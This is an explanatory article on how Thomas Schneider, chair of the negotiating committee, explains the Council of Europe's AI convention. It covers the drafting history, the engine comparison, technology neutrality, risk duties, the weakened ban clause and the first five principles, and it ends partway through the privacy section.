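# Thomas Schneider on the principles, remedies and procedural safeguards of the Council of Europe's AI convention

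## The convention and Schneider's part in it

The Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence (AI) is an international treaty about the effects of AI on people's rights and on democratic institutions. Its official title begins "Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights" and goes on to include democracy and the rule of law. It is no. 225 in the organisation's treaty series and opened for signature in Vilnius, Lithuania, on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe calls it the first legally binding international treaty in its field. It binds only the states and organisations that ratify it, and only once enough of them have done so. By late November 2026 two had ratified it, and it was not yet in force.

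Thomas Schneider, a Swiss diplomat, chaired the committee that negotiated the convention. He has explained it in talks and interviews since 2022, sometimes calling it by the shorter name "Vilnius Convention".

### The Council of Europe and its framework conventions

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, with 46 member states. It is separate from the European Union (EU), although all 27 EU states belong to it. The other 19 members include Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Ukraine. Unlike the EU, the Council of Europe cannot pass laws that apply directly in its member states. Its members draft treaties instead, and each government decides whether to join. The best known of these treaties is the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights applies. Some are open to states far outside Europe, such as the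 Convention on Cybercrime, which Kazakhstan joined in October 2026.

A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and general duties and leaves each state to choose the means. Under many articles of the AI convention, each Party "shall adopt or maintain" measures towards some end. A Party is a state or organisation that has ratified the convention and is bound by it once it is in force. Because Parties may "maintain" existing measures, a state whose law already achieves the end need not pass a new one. Under Article 6, Parties carry out the treaty's principles in a way that suits their own legal systems. The preamble also leaves room for later instruments on specific issues.

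Unlike the convention, the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, places duties directly on the companies that sell or use AI systems. Schneider drew this contrast in February 2024, during the talks, when he told the Italian news agency ANSA (2024) that the draft convention addressed only states, not companies or other private actors. The convention reaches companies through the measures governments take, and a main dispute in the talks was how firmly it should oblige governments to act.

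### Schneider as chair

Schneider, who holds the rank of ambassador, has long run international relations at the Swiss Federal Office of Communications. Before the AI talks, he chaired the Council of Europe's steering committee on media and the information society in 2018 and 2019, according to an OECD biography. He then sat on the bureau of the ad hoc committee that studied whether an AI treaty was feasible.

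That body's successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), negotiated the convention. Schneider chaired the committee from April 2022 to September 2024. At its meeting of 17 to 19 September 2024, it elected Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain as chair and Schneider as vice-chair until the end of 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2024). A new Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) took over on 1 January 2026. In April it elected Hernández Ramos as chair and Schneider as vice-chair, according to the Council of Europe's *CDNET holds its first plenary meeting in Strasbourg* (2026).

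Schneider's later post is relevant to how his more recent remarks are read, because since his election in April 2026 he has recommended the treaty as an officer of the committee responsible for promoting it. The Council of Europe's *New Committee Established* lists promoting signatures and ratifications among the CDNET's tasks. The committee is also custodian of the convention until the treaty enters into force and the Parties have a conference of their own.

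Schneider told the Swiss public broadcaster, in Swissinfo's *AI regulation*, that he had acted as a moderator and service provider in the negotiations and was not allowed to express his own opinion. When in doubt, he said, he would rather include another proposed amendment, even one he was sure would never win a majority. He also saw it as part of his mandate to seek a text that states outside Europe could sign. Some participants doubted that he had stayed neutral.

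As chair, Schneider is explaining a compromise, so the reason he gives for a clause is likely to be one that many governments could accept. It may not be his own reason or the one that persuaded any particular delegation. For example, when ANSA asked about an exemption for national security, which was still undecided, he said such exemptions are "sensitive but sometimes necessary". On companies, he described the debate without saying how it should end.

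### From the zero draft to Vilnius

The preparatory committee worked from 2019 to 2021. Schneider (2024) describes what followed in *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the slides for a talk in Luxembourg on 7 November 2024. By his account, the CAI first met in Rome on 4 April 2022, and a "zero draft", a first text for governments to work from, went out on 30 June.

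He presented that draft at the University of Zurich in November 2022. According to *Erste Erkenntnisse zu Transparenz, Diskriminierung und Manipulation*, a German-language report of the event (Graf, Obrecht and Weiner, 2022), he said the convention would set down basic principles for dealing with AI and would not regulate a market. It was still undecided whether to call it a convention or a framework convention. The committee had a mandate to finish by the end of 2023, a goal he considered very ambitious, and much depended on how quickly the EU's members and the European Commission could agree on a common position.

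Negotiations proper began on 1 January 2023 and ran about ten weeks over schedule. The CAI adopted the text on 14 March 2024. The Committee of Ministers, where member governments take the organisation's decisions, adopted it on 17 May, and the signing ceremony took place in Vilnius on 5 September.

The Council of Europe's 46 member states negotiated the convention with the EU and eleven non-members: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Australia, Japan, Israel and the Holy See. The eleven could speak but not vote, Swissinfo reported. According to the Council of Europe, 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry also took part.

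It is less clear how much influence those 68 had. On his slides, Schneider credited them with participating actively and proposing text "until the very last day of negotiations". Swissinfo reported that governments met in a closed drafting group, and that outsiders could comment and propose amendments only in plenary sessions. Schneider defended the arrangement by saying that delegates need a setting where they feel comfortable enough to compromise. The two descriptions are compatible, since campaigners could propose wording until the end without being in the room when governments traded one clause against another.

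### The treaty in outline

The finished convention has a preamble and 36 articles in eight chapters.

| Chapter | Articles | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| I. General provisions | 1–3 | Purpose, definition of an AI system, scope |
| II. General obligations | 4–5 | Human rights; democratic processes and the rule of law |
| III. Principles | 6–13 | General approach (Article 6) and the seven principles (Articles 7–13) |
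| IV. Remedies | 14–15 | Remedies; procedural safeguards |
| V. Risks and adverse impacts | 16 | Risk and impact management |
| VI. Implementation | 17–22 | Non-discrimination, disability and children, public consultation, digital skills, existing and wider rights |
| VII. Follow-up and co-operation | 23–26 | Conference of the Parties, reporting, co-operation, national oversight |
| VIII. Final clauses | 27–36 | Signature, entry into force, amendments, reservations, withdrawal |

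The convention's principles are general duties on matters such as transparency, privacy and equality. A remedy lets a person whose rights were violated have the violation examined and put right. Procedural safeguards protect people in how decisions are made and challenged, for example by telling them that an AI system is involved. Nearly every duty applies to "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems, which covers all stages from design through use to retirement.

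The convention's outline grew during the talks. The zero draft that Schneider described in Zurich had five chapters: general provisions, principles, risk assessment with possible bans, implementation and co-operation, and final provisions. He mentioned no separate chapter on remedies, but the final text has one. On his Luxembourg slides, he listed the requirements that remedies should place on those who build and use AI as one of the challenges of the negotiation.

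### Existing rights, applied to AI

Schneider describes the treaty's purpose in much the same way wherever he speaks. *AI Governance Day*, a report by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, quotes him as saying in 2024 that the drafters did not work "in a spirit to create new human rights". He said they wanted existing rights, and existing protections for democracy and the rule of law, to apply where AI is used. His Luxembourg slides add that the treaty should not weaken existing protections in any country.

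The convention's text supports both parts of Schneider's claim. Article 1 sets the aim that activities in the lifecycle of AI systems be fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 4 ties that aim to existing obligations under international law and each Party's domestic law. Under Article 21, the convention may not be read as limiting rights that people hold under other laws or treaties, and Article 22 allows a Party to protect people further.

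The convention will therefore not protect everyone equally. Norway is bound by the European Convention on Human Rights and Japan is not, so the same general duty would be based on different legal commitments in the two countries. The Parties would share an obligation to extend their own existing protections to AI.

Schneider's slides say that the treaty creates no new substantive rights, but it does place new duties on governments. Parties must have measures for assessing the risks of AI systems (Article 16), report to the other Parties (Article 24) and set up or designate an independent oversight mechanism (Article 26). Schneider also wrote on the slides that the treaty aims to fill legal gaps left by fast technological change. In the last months of the talks, the news site Euractiv judged the latest draft to be more of a declaration than a binding treaty, according to Swissinfo. That criticism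 fits the looser clauses better than these three duties, because a government could clearly fail to meet any of them.

### Signatures, ratifications and entry into force

A signature shows that a government supports a treaty and may go on to join it. The government agrees to be bound later, when it ratifies the treaty. Under Article 30, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, before it can enter into force. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after three more months have passed.

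When Schneider told a summit in Delhi in February 2026 that he hoped the convention would enter into force "very soon", nobody had ratified it. The EU became the first to do so on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so only Bosnia and Herzegovina counts towards the three member states required. The treaty still needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from member states. If all three arrived in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

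Some web pages wrongly state that the convention entered into force in November 2025, half a year before the first ratification. The Council of Europe's overview can also mislead readers, because it lists the EU under "Parties" although the treaty does not yet bind anyone.

The Council of Europe (2026) reported that Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, and the organisation's treaty notices show no further signatures up to late November. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the signatories as fifteen member states, the EU, and five of the eleven non-members that took part in the talks (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). Switzerland, Schneider's country, signed in March 2025 but has not ratified. The United States signed on the first day,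 although Schneider had told Swissinfo some months earlier that he did not know whether it would. American ratification would need two thirds of the Senate, and Swissinfo reported that lawmakers there thought it unlikely.

Schneider wrote on his slides that 36 countries signed the convention on the first day. Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention* lists ten signatories: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Schneider reached 36 by counting each of the EU's 27 members, but the EU signed as a single organisation and none of the 27 has signed in its own name.

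### The record of Schneider's views

The sources for Schneider's explanations are not equally good evidence of what he thinks. He wrote the Luxembourg slides himself, but their bullet points show what he chose to stress and seldom why. The Zurich report includes his reasons, but as paraphrased in German by other people, and it concerns a draft that later changed a great deal. He gave the ANSA and Swissinfo interviews during the talks, when he had most reason to be guarded, and the English version of the Swissinfo interview is adapted from German.

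Schneider's speeches are mostly available as machine-made transcripts. The one from Delhi, in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026), repeats whole phrases and garbles others. In it he says he led negotiations among 55 countries, but the official lists of members and non-members add up to 57. EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024), the record of a session he moderated at a European forum on internet governance, carries a warning that its accuracy cannot be guaranteed, and the transcript misspells the name of the Council of Europe's Secretary General. Such passages are reliable evidence of the general line of his argument but not of his exact wording.

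Official notices give even less detail. The Council of Europe's *Ambassador Thomas Schneider highlights practical implementation of AI governance at WSIS Forum* (2026) summarises his Geneva talk in two sentences, without quoting him. Across all these formats, Schneider returns to a few themes, such as a comparison of AI with engines, the need for a treaty that states outside Europe can join, and the leeway the treaty leaves to governments. He says much less about individual duties, and the Luxembourg slides list the seven principles by name only.

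## Why the duties are general, technology-neutral and cover the whole lifecycle

Schneider usually explains the convention's general wording by comparing AI with engines. On a June 2024 panel, transcribed in EuroDIG's *Innovation and ethical implication* (2024), he described how he came to the comparison. When ChatGPT appeared, Swiss journalists and members of parliament wanted to know what AI was and what to do about it. They hoped for one law or government office that would solve all the problems. Schneider, who describes himself as an economist and not a lawyer, replied that the world had never dealt with engines that way.

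### The engine comparison

On his Luxembourg slides, Schneider compares AI, which is replacing repetitive cognitive work, to engines, which replaced repetitive physical work. People use engines for purposes as different as driving cars, flying aircraft and running factory machines. He says there is no single law for all these uses and no UN agency for engines. Instead, thousands of technical, legal and social norms govern them.

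In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, his statement to the Delhi summit, Schneider (2026) lists what those norms cover. Some apply to the vehicles and machines that engines drive, and others to the infrastructure these need. Others set requirements and liabilities for the people who develop and operate the machines, or protect the people the machines affect.

Countries also agree on such rules more for some uses than for others. Pilots can land anywhere in the world under the same procedures, but British drivers keep to the left and some German motorways have no speed limit. Schneider told the panel that attitudes to risk come from a country's culture and history, so governments will never harmonise them completely.

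He concludes that the law should treat AI according to what it does and whom it affects or, as the ITU quotes him, "the function of the engine, the effect of the tool". His clearest example came when Emily Khachatryan, of the Council of Europe's youth advisory council, asked the panel whether governments should ban AI surveillance at borders or allow it under human supervision. Schneider replied that recognising faces or emotions may solve a big problem in medicine, but the same technology "can be a disaster" when used for another purpose elsewhere. Each context therefore needs its own rules. He hoped the convention would help with guidance "on a very high abstract principle level", and said that people would have to work out the concrete answers in each context.

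Border control is already a specific context, so this reply left Khachatryan's question open. Vanja Skoric, of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, answered it more directly by saying that nobody should use a system that breaches human rights. The convention follows Schneider's approach and does not list acceptable and unacceptable uses of face recognition.

### How AI differs from engines

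Schneider points out in his slides that the comparison has limits: "AI-systems are not engines, data is not oil". AI and data are immaterial, so people can copy, move and use them anywhere, and the way AI systems work also changes. He told the June panel that countries would probably have to harmonise their rules more for AI than they did for engines.

Even with this concession, rules can depend on how a system is used, because a copied face-recognition system still does one thing in a hospital and another at a border. His case for national variety is weaker, because a company can develop an AI system under one country's rules and offer it in dozens of others on the same day, whereas British driving rules have little effect in France.

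Schneider said in Delhi that national rules should be "at least interoperable", even if they are not identical, meaning that different legal systems should be able to work together. The convention gives its Parties common principles for that purpose, but not detailed common procedures like those that let an aircraft land in any country. It therefore provides less harmonisation than his remark about copying seems to call for.

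The comparison also leaves room for rules on the technology itself. In the ITU's 2024 quotation, Schneider said the law's concern was "not the engine", but in Delhi he said existing norms regulate "not only the engines themselves" but also the machines they drive. By analogy, a government could set requirements for powerful AI models as well as for their uses. The convention allows this but does not require it, because under Article 1 a Party's measures may be specific or horizontal (applying across all sectors).

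### A definition that names no technique

In his slides, Schneider describes the treaty as "essentially technology neutral" and says it "does not regulate technology". The treaty is written this way so that it will last. In December 2024 he told the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF) that a convention meant to hold for ten, or hopefully twenty, years has to be very general, according to the transcript in the IGF's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024).

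Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions" that can influence physical or virtual environments. The definition does not mention neural networks, language models or any other method, so a new technique would fall under it without an amendment.

An earlier definition of AI systems was less technology-neutral. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published that July, covered algorithmic systems that used "computational methods derived from statistics or other mathematical techniques" and would have let the Parties reinterpret the definition as technology developed. By December 2023 the negotiators had replaced that definition with almost the final wording, which the legal scholar Stoyanova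 (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, finds consistent with the definition in the EU's AI Act.

The treaty is neutral between kinds of AI, but it separates AI from other software. A program that only carries out rules written by people does not obviously "infer" anything, so the convention might not apply to it. Yet if a government used such a program to refuse someone a benefit, the effect on that person could be the same as if an AI system had done it. Schneider's emphasis on effects, taken strictly, would cover both cases. A treaty about AI has to draw a line somewhere, and his slides list the definition of AI first among the challenges of regulating it.

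### From four stages to a lifecycle

The drafts show how the duties came to cover the whole lifecycle and how the clauses on research and bans changed over the same months.

| Text | What the duties cover | Research and development | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 draft | "Design, development, use and decommissioning" | Outside the treaty, unless testing or use could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law | Parties must put in place mechanisms for a moratorium, a ban or other measures |
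| December 2023 draft | "Activities within the lifecycle" in most articles | Three competing options | Same duty, in brackets because governments had not agreed on it |
| Final text, 2024 | "Activities within the lifecycle", including in the preamble | Outside the treaty if the system is not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law | Parties must assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures |

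At the start of 2023, the preamble of the Council of Europe's revised zero draft still referred only to the "application" of AI systems. The July draft listed the same four lifecycle stages in nearly every article. The December 2023 draft replaced this list in most places with "activities within the lifecycle", and the March 2024 text also used that phrase in the preamble. The new phrase is shorter and makes it harder to argue that a step such as collecting data or monitoring a system after its release falls between two stages.

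Schneider has said much less about the lifecycle than about engines. He comes closest to giving a reason on his slides, where he remarks that AI systems evolve. A check made before release will not catch a fault that develops later. In his Delhi statement, he also mentions the liability of people who develop machines, alongside those who operate them. The treaty's duties on risk provide a more direct reason. They include testing before first use and keeping records, and a government cannot arrange for either if its duties begin only once a system is in use.

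### The limit for research

Under Article 3, the convention does not apply to research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory testing a recruitment tool on invented applications would probably fall outside the treaty, but could come within it by testing the tool on real applicants. At the IGF, a speaker who was evidently the British delegate Mauricio Gibson stressed that the clause does not exclude every form of research. Parties must still share relevant information about risks that arise in research.

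David Fairchild, who led Canada's delegation, told a second EuroDIG session in June 2024 that the negotiators had spent a lot of time on how to protect research from regulation while still respecting rights. One option in the December draft would have protected any research that complied with a country's own law. An alternative proposal would have applied the treaty to research wherever it formed part of designing or developing an AI system.

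At the same session Hernández Ramos, who led Spain's delegation, called the conflict between innovation and human rights a false one, because innovation should respect rights from the start. Schneider, who was moderating, disagreed and said that in reality there is a tension, because competition gives companies a reason to go to the limits of what human rights allow. The research clause makes more sense on Schneider's view, since there would be little need to shield research from the treaty if innovation and human rights never conflicted.

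### Duties that grow with the risk

The convention covers every kind of AI at every stage of its lifecycle, so it needs a way to treat a spelling checker differently from a system that helps to decide asylum claims. Article 1 therefore requires governments' measures to be "graduated and differentiated" according to how severe and how probable the harm is. Schneider's slides give the same two criteria.

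Article 16 applies the idea to risk management by requiring each Party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of a system's context and intended use and, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights are at stake. Parties must ensure that the process is repeated throughout the lifecycle, with monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before a system's first use and after any significant change.

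The July 2023 draft would have made governments consider how long a harm lasts and whether it can be reversed. It would also have made them require, where appropriate, publication of what had been done about the risks. The final article has neither requirement. Stoyanova also criticises the article's vocabulary, which moves between "risks", "adverse impacts" and "potential impacts" without explaining how they differ.

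Unlike the EU's AI Act, the convention does not sort AI systems into risk classes. According to Stoyanova, its first draft had levels of risk, some of which could have led to bans. The negotiators removed the levels early on, and she could not establish why because the talks were confidential.

For practical risk assessment, Schneider points to HUDERIA, his committee's method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. He told the IGF that such methods matter because the treaty is so general. The committee had just adopted a 20-page guide and planned a more detailed document with questionnaires for the following year. The guide is not binding, so a government can fulfil Article 16 in another way.

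### What became of the bans

In February 2024, ANSA began its report on Schneider by saying that the Council of Europe was calling for a global ban on AI practices that undermine democracy, from the amplification of disinformation to mass surveillance. The agency mentioned the ban in its own words, and on this point quoted only the phrase "clear signal" from Schneider, to describe the message that the new rules would send.

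The latest public draft at that time contained a fairly strong clause, still in brackets. It would have required governments to put in place "mechanisms for a moratorium or ban", or other appropriate measures, for certain uses of AI that were incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The clause came from the July draft, which marks it as a proposal by the chair and the secretariat. Schneider therefore helped propose the stronger version, though he did so as chair.

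Three weeks after the ANSA report, which could have led readers to expect prohibitions, the committee adopted a weaker text that contains none. The last paragraph of Article 16 obliges each Party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" where it considers certain uses incompatible with those values. Each government judges for itself which uses are incompatible, and it can meet the duty by considering a ban and deciding against it.

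Switzerland shows how this may work in practice. According to datenrecht.ch's *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)*, the Swiss government, the Federal Council, told parliament in May 2025 that it could ban certain practices if necessary, but it was too early to name specific measures.

### A clear "what" and an open "how"

Schneider closed the second EuroDIG session by summing up the treaty as "obligations in the what, with quite an option in the how", adding "but the what is clear". In Delhi he made the same point, calling the principles "simple and clear" and saying that states have enough leeway to fit them into their own legal traditions.

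The treaty's official commentary makes a similar distinction. In a passage that Stoyanova quotes, it calls the duty to protect human rights in Article 4 "an obligation of result and not an obligation of means". Governments can choose their methods, provided that the result complies with their existing human rights obligations. Stoyanova finds this confusing because, under human rights law, harm alone does not prove that a state has broken its obligations. Courts also ask what the state knew and what it could reasonably have done. If she is right, what Article 4 requires of governments is less clear than Schneider suggests, because the treaty does not say what result they have to achieve.

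The EU and Switzerland show how much freedom parties have in implementing the convention. The EU will implement it through its AI Act and other existing EU law. Switzerland has no general AI law and does not intend to copy the EU's. In February 2025 the Federal Council decided to ratify the convention and to change Swiss law sector by sector where possible. General rules will apply only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection.

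According to OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from Schneider's office, one part of the work is a bill with rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The other is a plan for legally non-binding measures, such as industry standards and voluntary commitments. By October 2026 the office had surveyed federal agencies about their AI measures in fields such as transport, energy and health. It had also written a guide, with ready-made text, for companies and associations that want to draw up their own codes of conduct.

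Schneider called this approach a "middle way" in *Geneva as a stage*, a 2026 interview with SATW, the Swiss academy of engineering sciences. He said the bill will focus on the public sector, with some binding rules for private actors where fundamental rights require them, for example on transparency.

Switzerland's plan closely matches his engine comparison, and it also shows how long the approach takes. The government originally meant to put the bill out for consultation by the end of 2026, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence*. It now plans to do so in spring 2027, more than two years after the decision to ratify. Schneider told SATW that legislative procedures have become too slow for technological change. General wording may keep the treaty from going out of date, but the detailed national rules it relies on will still need regular revision.

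### Does this freedom empty the treaty?

Wolfgang Benedek of the University of Graz put the main objection to Schneider's panel at the second EuroDIG session. He said the convention's advantage over UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is that it binds states, but that states seem fairly free to choose how to carry it out, whether by law or by letting companies regulate themselves. He asked what a binding treaty adds if self-regulation is enough.

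Fairchild answered that "a half loaf is better than no loaf". He said that getting a treaty is sometimes more important than getting the language right, and that the Parties could strengthen it later with additional protocols. Hernández Ramos saw no difficulty for the EU's 27 members, which have the AI Act. For other countries, he thought a general agreement was better than nothing, and that one had to trust them to want to regulate. He had already told the audience that Spain and others wanted more, including a specific bill of rights for AI. Some governments did not want detailed international law before they had their own national laws, and general principles were the only way to keep their support.

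These answers defend the treaty as the best that was available, and they largely accept Benedek's description of it. They also explain the general wording differently from Schneider, who presents it as the right way to govern a technology with many uses. Hernández Ramos presents it as a compromise needed to reach agreement. Both reasons probably played a part. A Council of Europe study had made the case for a framework convention in 2020, before Schneider's committee existed. As Stoyanova summarises it, the case was that detailed duties might be premature, that rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and that states would be more willing to join a framework convention.

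An image Fairchild used earlier in the session answers Benedek better. He said the treaty requires each country to have a cat that catches mice, whatever its colour or the length of its tail. On this reading, self-regulation is acceptable only if it works. The image appears again in the IGF transcript, where the speaker is unnamed and follows directly after Schneider. The words are Fairchild's, since the speaker explains Canada's position and Schneider then thanks him for "the very good picture".

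Stoyanova goes further than the negotiators and argues that abstract duties are not necessarily weaker. Her example is the EU's AI Act, which places its strictest requirements for permitted systems on those it classes as "high-risk". A system for examining asylum claims is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, but it is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a "narrow procedural task". Developers and authorities can dispute whether each such exception applies. The convention has no high-risk class, so its general duties apply to any system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

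This shows that detailed rules can have gaps, but it does not answer Benedek. A system in the EU's high-risk class must meet specific requirements, while a government may be able to satisfy the convention with much lighter measures for the same system. Stoyanova herself concludes that the negotiators reduced protection between the first draft and the last.

Her more promising argument is that judgments of the European Court of Human Rights could add detail to the AI convention's principles. The court often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. Countries outside its jurisdiction, such as Canada and Japan, would have to find that detail in their own laws and in discussions among the Parties.

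## What the seven principles require

Articles 7 to 13 set out the convention's seven principles, all of them duties of governments, in eight sentences. According to Digital Watch, Jasper Finke, one of the experts who helped shape the treaty, said lack of time was one reason for choosing abstract principles over specific rules.

How much a government has to do depends largely on the verb.

| Article | Principle | What each Party must do |
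|---|---|---|
| 7 | Human dignity and individual autonomy | "Adopt or maintain measures to respect" both |
| 8 | Transparency and oversight | "Adopt or maintain measures to ensure" that adequate requirements are in place |
| 9 | Accountability and responsibility | "Adopt or maintain measures to ensure" both when AI causes harm |
| 10 | Equality and non-discrimination | Adopt or maintain measures "with a view to ensuring" respect for equality, and others "aimed at overcoming inequalities" |
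| 11 | Privacy and personal data protection | "Adopt or maintain measures to ensure" protection and safeguards |
| 12 | Reliability | Take measures, "as appropriate", to "promote" reliability and trust |
| 13 | Safe innovation | It "is called upon to enable", "as appropriate", controlled test environments |

A government that must "ensure" something has to put effective rules in place. One that must "promote" something has to make an effort, and one that "is called upon" to act could arguably decline without breaking the treaty.

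The treaty's official commentary explains what the terms cover. It is not an authoritative interpretation, and many of the measures it gives as examples are optional for governments.

### Human dignity and individual autonomy

According to the commentary, respect for dignity means that AI should not reduce people to "mere data points" or undermine their ability to act for themselves, and that machines should not be presented as human in a way that interferes with dignity. Autonomy means that people make their own choices, without coercion, and control how AI affects their lives. The drafters thought this principle especially fitting because AI systems can imitate and manipulate people. For example, a company might design a chatbot to seem lonely so that users keep paying for its company. A government could address this under Article 7 with a new law or existing consumer law.

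In his Delhi statement of February 2026, Schneider said that AI "must strengthen and not weaken the dignity and autonomy of all people". He also described the convention as a way for societies to innovate with AI while upholding both, but he did not say what either principle would require a government to do.

At the June 2024 session that EuroDIG transcribed, Hernández Ramos said that the two features of AI that cause the most trouble for democracy are its ability to take decisions autonomously and its ability to learn by itself. His answer to both was individual autonomy, which he took to mean that every human being must count as an individual and not as "part of a profile". He found this principle in Article 7, Article 1 and the spirit of the whole convention. Article 1 does not mention autonomy, although the preamble does.

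The commentary's phrase about data points supports his reading, but taken strictly, that reading would rule out much of what organisations use AI for. A bank's credit model, for instance, uses the past behaviour of similar people to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, and Article 7 does not forbid this.

A narrower version would let people refuse such treatment when the stakes are high. Stoyanova recounts that the study preceding the negotiations took this view, holding that people should in principle be able to choose not to deal with an AI system, and not to be subject to AI decisions that significantly affect their lives. The first drafts contained such rights, but the final treaty omits them and the commentary doesn't mention them.

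### Transparency and oversight

Article 8 requires transparency and oversight rules that suit the context and the risk. Stoyanova found that its wording hardly changed during the talks. The one notable addition, made in December 2023, requires the rules to also cover identifying AI-generated content.

The commentary distinguishes two aspects of transparency. Explainability is the ability to give an understandable reason why a system produced a particular output. For example, if a bank used AI to refuse someone a loan, the bank could explain the decision by listing the factors the system used. Interpretability is the ability to understand how the system arrives at its outputs.

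This might not tell the applicant much. According to the commentary, even a system's developers often cannot trace exactly how it reached an output, and governments should balance openness against privacy, trade secrets and national security. The applicant might therefore learn that income and address both counted, but not how much each mattered.

Oversight covers human supervision of AI systems, audits and the work of regulators. The commentary suggests that governments could also protect employees from retaliation for reporting misconduct.

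Schneider lists transparency and oversight on his Luxembourg slides without comment, but his remarks on disinformation at EuroDIG are relevant to labelling AI content. He asked whether people really wanted a binding treaty to make states regulate the media on questions of truth. In Switzerland, he said, it would be impossible for the state to tell the media what is right or wrong. Labels and watermarks (recognisable signatures embedded in an AI system's output) largely avoid this problem because they show where a video came from, not whether its message is true. The commentary recommends them only as far as they are available and have proved effective.

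### Accountability and responsibility

Suppose a hospital's AI system wrongly gives an urgent patient low priority. The developer blames the hospital's data, the hospital blames the software, and the doctor says she followed the recommendation. Article 9 requires the government to have measures that make someone answerable for the harm to the patient's rights.

The commentary calls for clear lines of responsibility, so that a decision can be traced back to particular people or organisations. Existing civil, criminal or administrative law may be enough if it works for AI. The principle also requires governments to have measures that make those responsible for AI systems consider the risks in advance.

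Article 9 leaves it to national or EU law to determine how to divide the blame between the developer, the hospital and the doctor, and whether the patient has to prove that any of them was at fault. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), which asked EU governments to approve the treaty, lists the EU's rules on liability for defective products among the laws that complement the AI Act in this area.

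Stoyanova finds it unclear why the article refers to both accountability and responsibility, since accountability is usually the broader and vaguer term. Schneider's slides give the principle as a heading and do not explain the choice. In a separate list of the risks and fears that AI raises, he puts a question mark after "liability".

### Equality and non-discrimination

On a slide about the challenges of the negotiation, Schneider wrote: "Principle of non-discrimination: what grounds?" A ground is a characteristic, such as sex, ethnic origin or disability, that the law forbids as a basis for unequal treatment. He did not say which grounds were in dispute or which governments objected to them.

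The negotiators settled the matter by not listing grounds of discrimination. Article 10 names gender equality and otherwise refers to the prohibition of discrimination "as provided under applicable international and domestic law". Article 17 requires Parties to carry out the convention without discrimination "on any ground", but again in line with their existing international obligations.

This solution allowed governments to agree on the principle without agreeing on the grounds of discrimination it covers. A country whose law protects people from discrimination over their sexual orientation must extend that protection to AI, while a country without such a law can argue that Article 10 requires nothing new of it. The convention adds no grounds to the minimum that other treaties already set, although the European Commission describes it as "a common minimum standard" for protecting human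 rights where AI is used.

A Dutch case illustrates how existing law can apply to AI. Robin Aïsha Pocornie, a computer scientist, challenged a facial recognition algorithm as discriminatory. Digital Watch's *Workshop 1*, a record of a 2025 EuroDIG session, describes her as the first person to establish case law on algorithmic discrimination in the Netherlands. The convention was not in force, so she relied on other law. Article 10 would require every Party to have measures that make its own equality law work for AI in this way.

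Under the article's second paragraph, each Party also "undertakes" to adopt or maintain measures to overcome inequalities. According to the commentary, these are structural and historical inequalities, and it is not enough to stop treating individuals less favourably.

In early 2024, several participants in the talks complained to Swissinfo that the draft was no longer about equality and non-discrimination. Stoyanova traces a more mixed drafting history. The first drafts had an article on people in vulnerable situations, who now appear only in the preamble. But the wording on inequalities became stronger. The drafts of July and December 2023 only "called upon" governments to act against them, while the final text uses "undertakes".

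Measures against inequality can themselves be controversial. At EuroDIG, Jörn Erbguth of the University of Geneva asked about "positive bias", meaning developers' deliberate changes to make a system give answers society likes, and whether people should have a right to more neutral systems. Fairchild replied that the committee was examining how to address bias as part of its work on HUDERIA, its risk assessment method. Canada had contributed a case study from its immigration department, which uses many AI systems. Article 10 aims at "fair, just and equitable outcomes", which may justify some deliberate correction, but only within each Party's existing human rights obligations, and it leaves Erbguth's question open.

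### Privacy and personal data

Article 11 requires governments to ensure that people's privacy and personal data are protected and that individuals have effective guarantees and safeguards. Both requirements refer to existing law, and according to the commentary, the article does not require any particular regulatory measures. Stoyanova concludes from the public drafts that the article was uncontested.

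Existing law differs greatly between countries. The EU has the General Data Protection Regulation. Fairchild told the EuroDIG audience that Canada had not joined Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty, and was still trying to pass a new law of its own. Under Convention 108+, a decision that significantly affects someone may not be based solely on automated processing without considering that person's views, a right with no equivalent in the AI convention.

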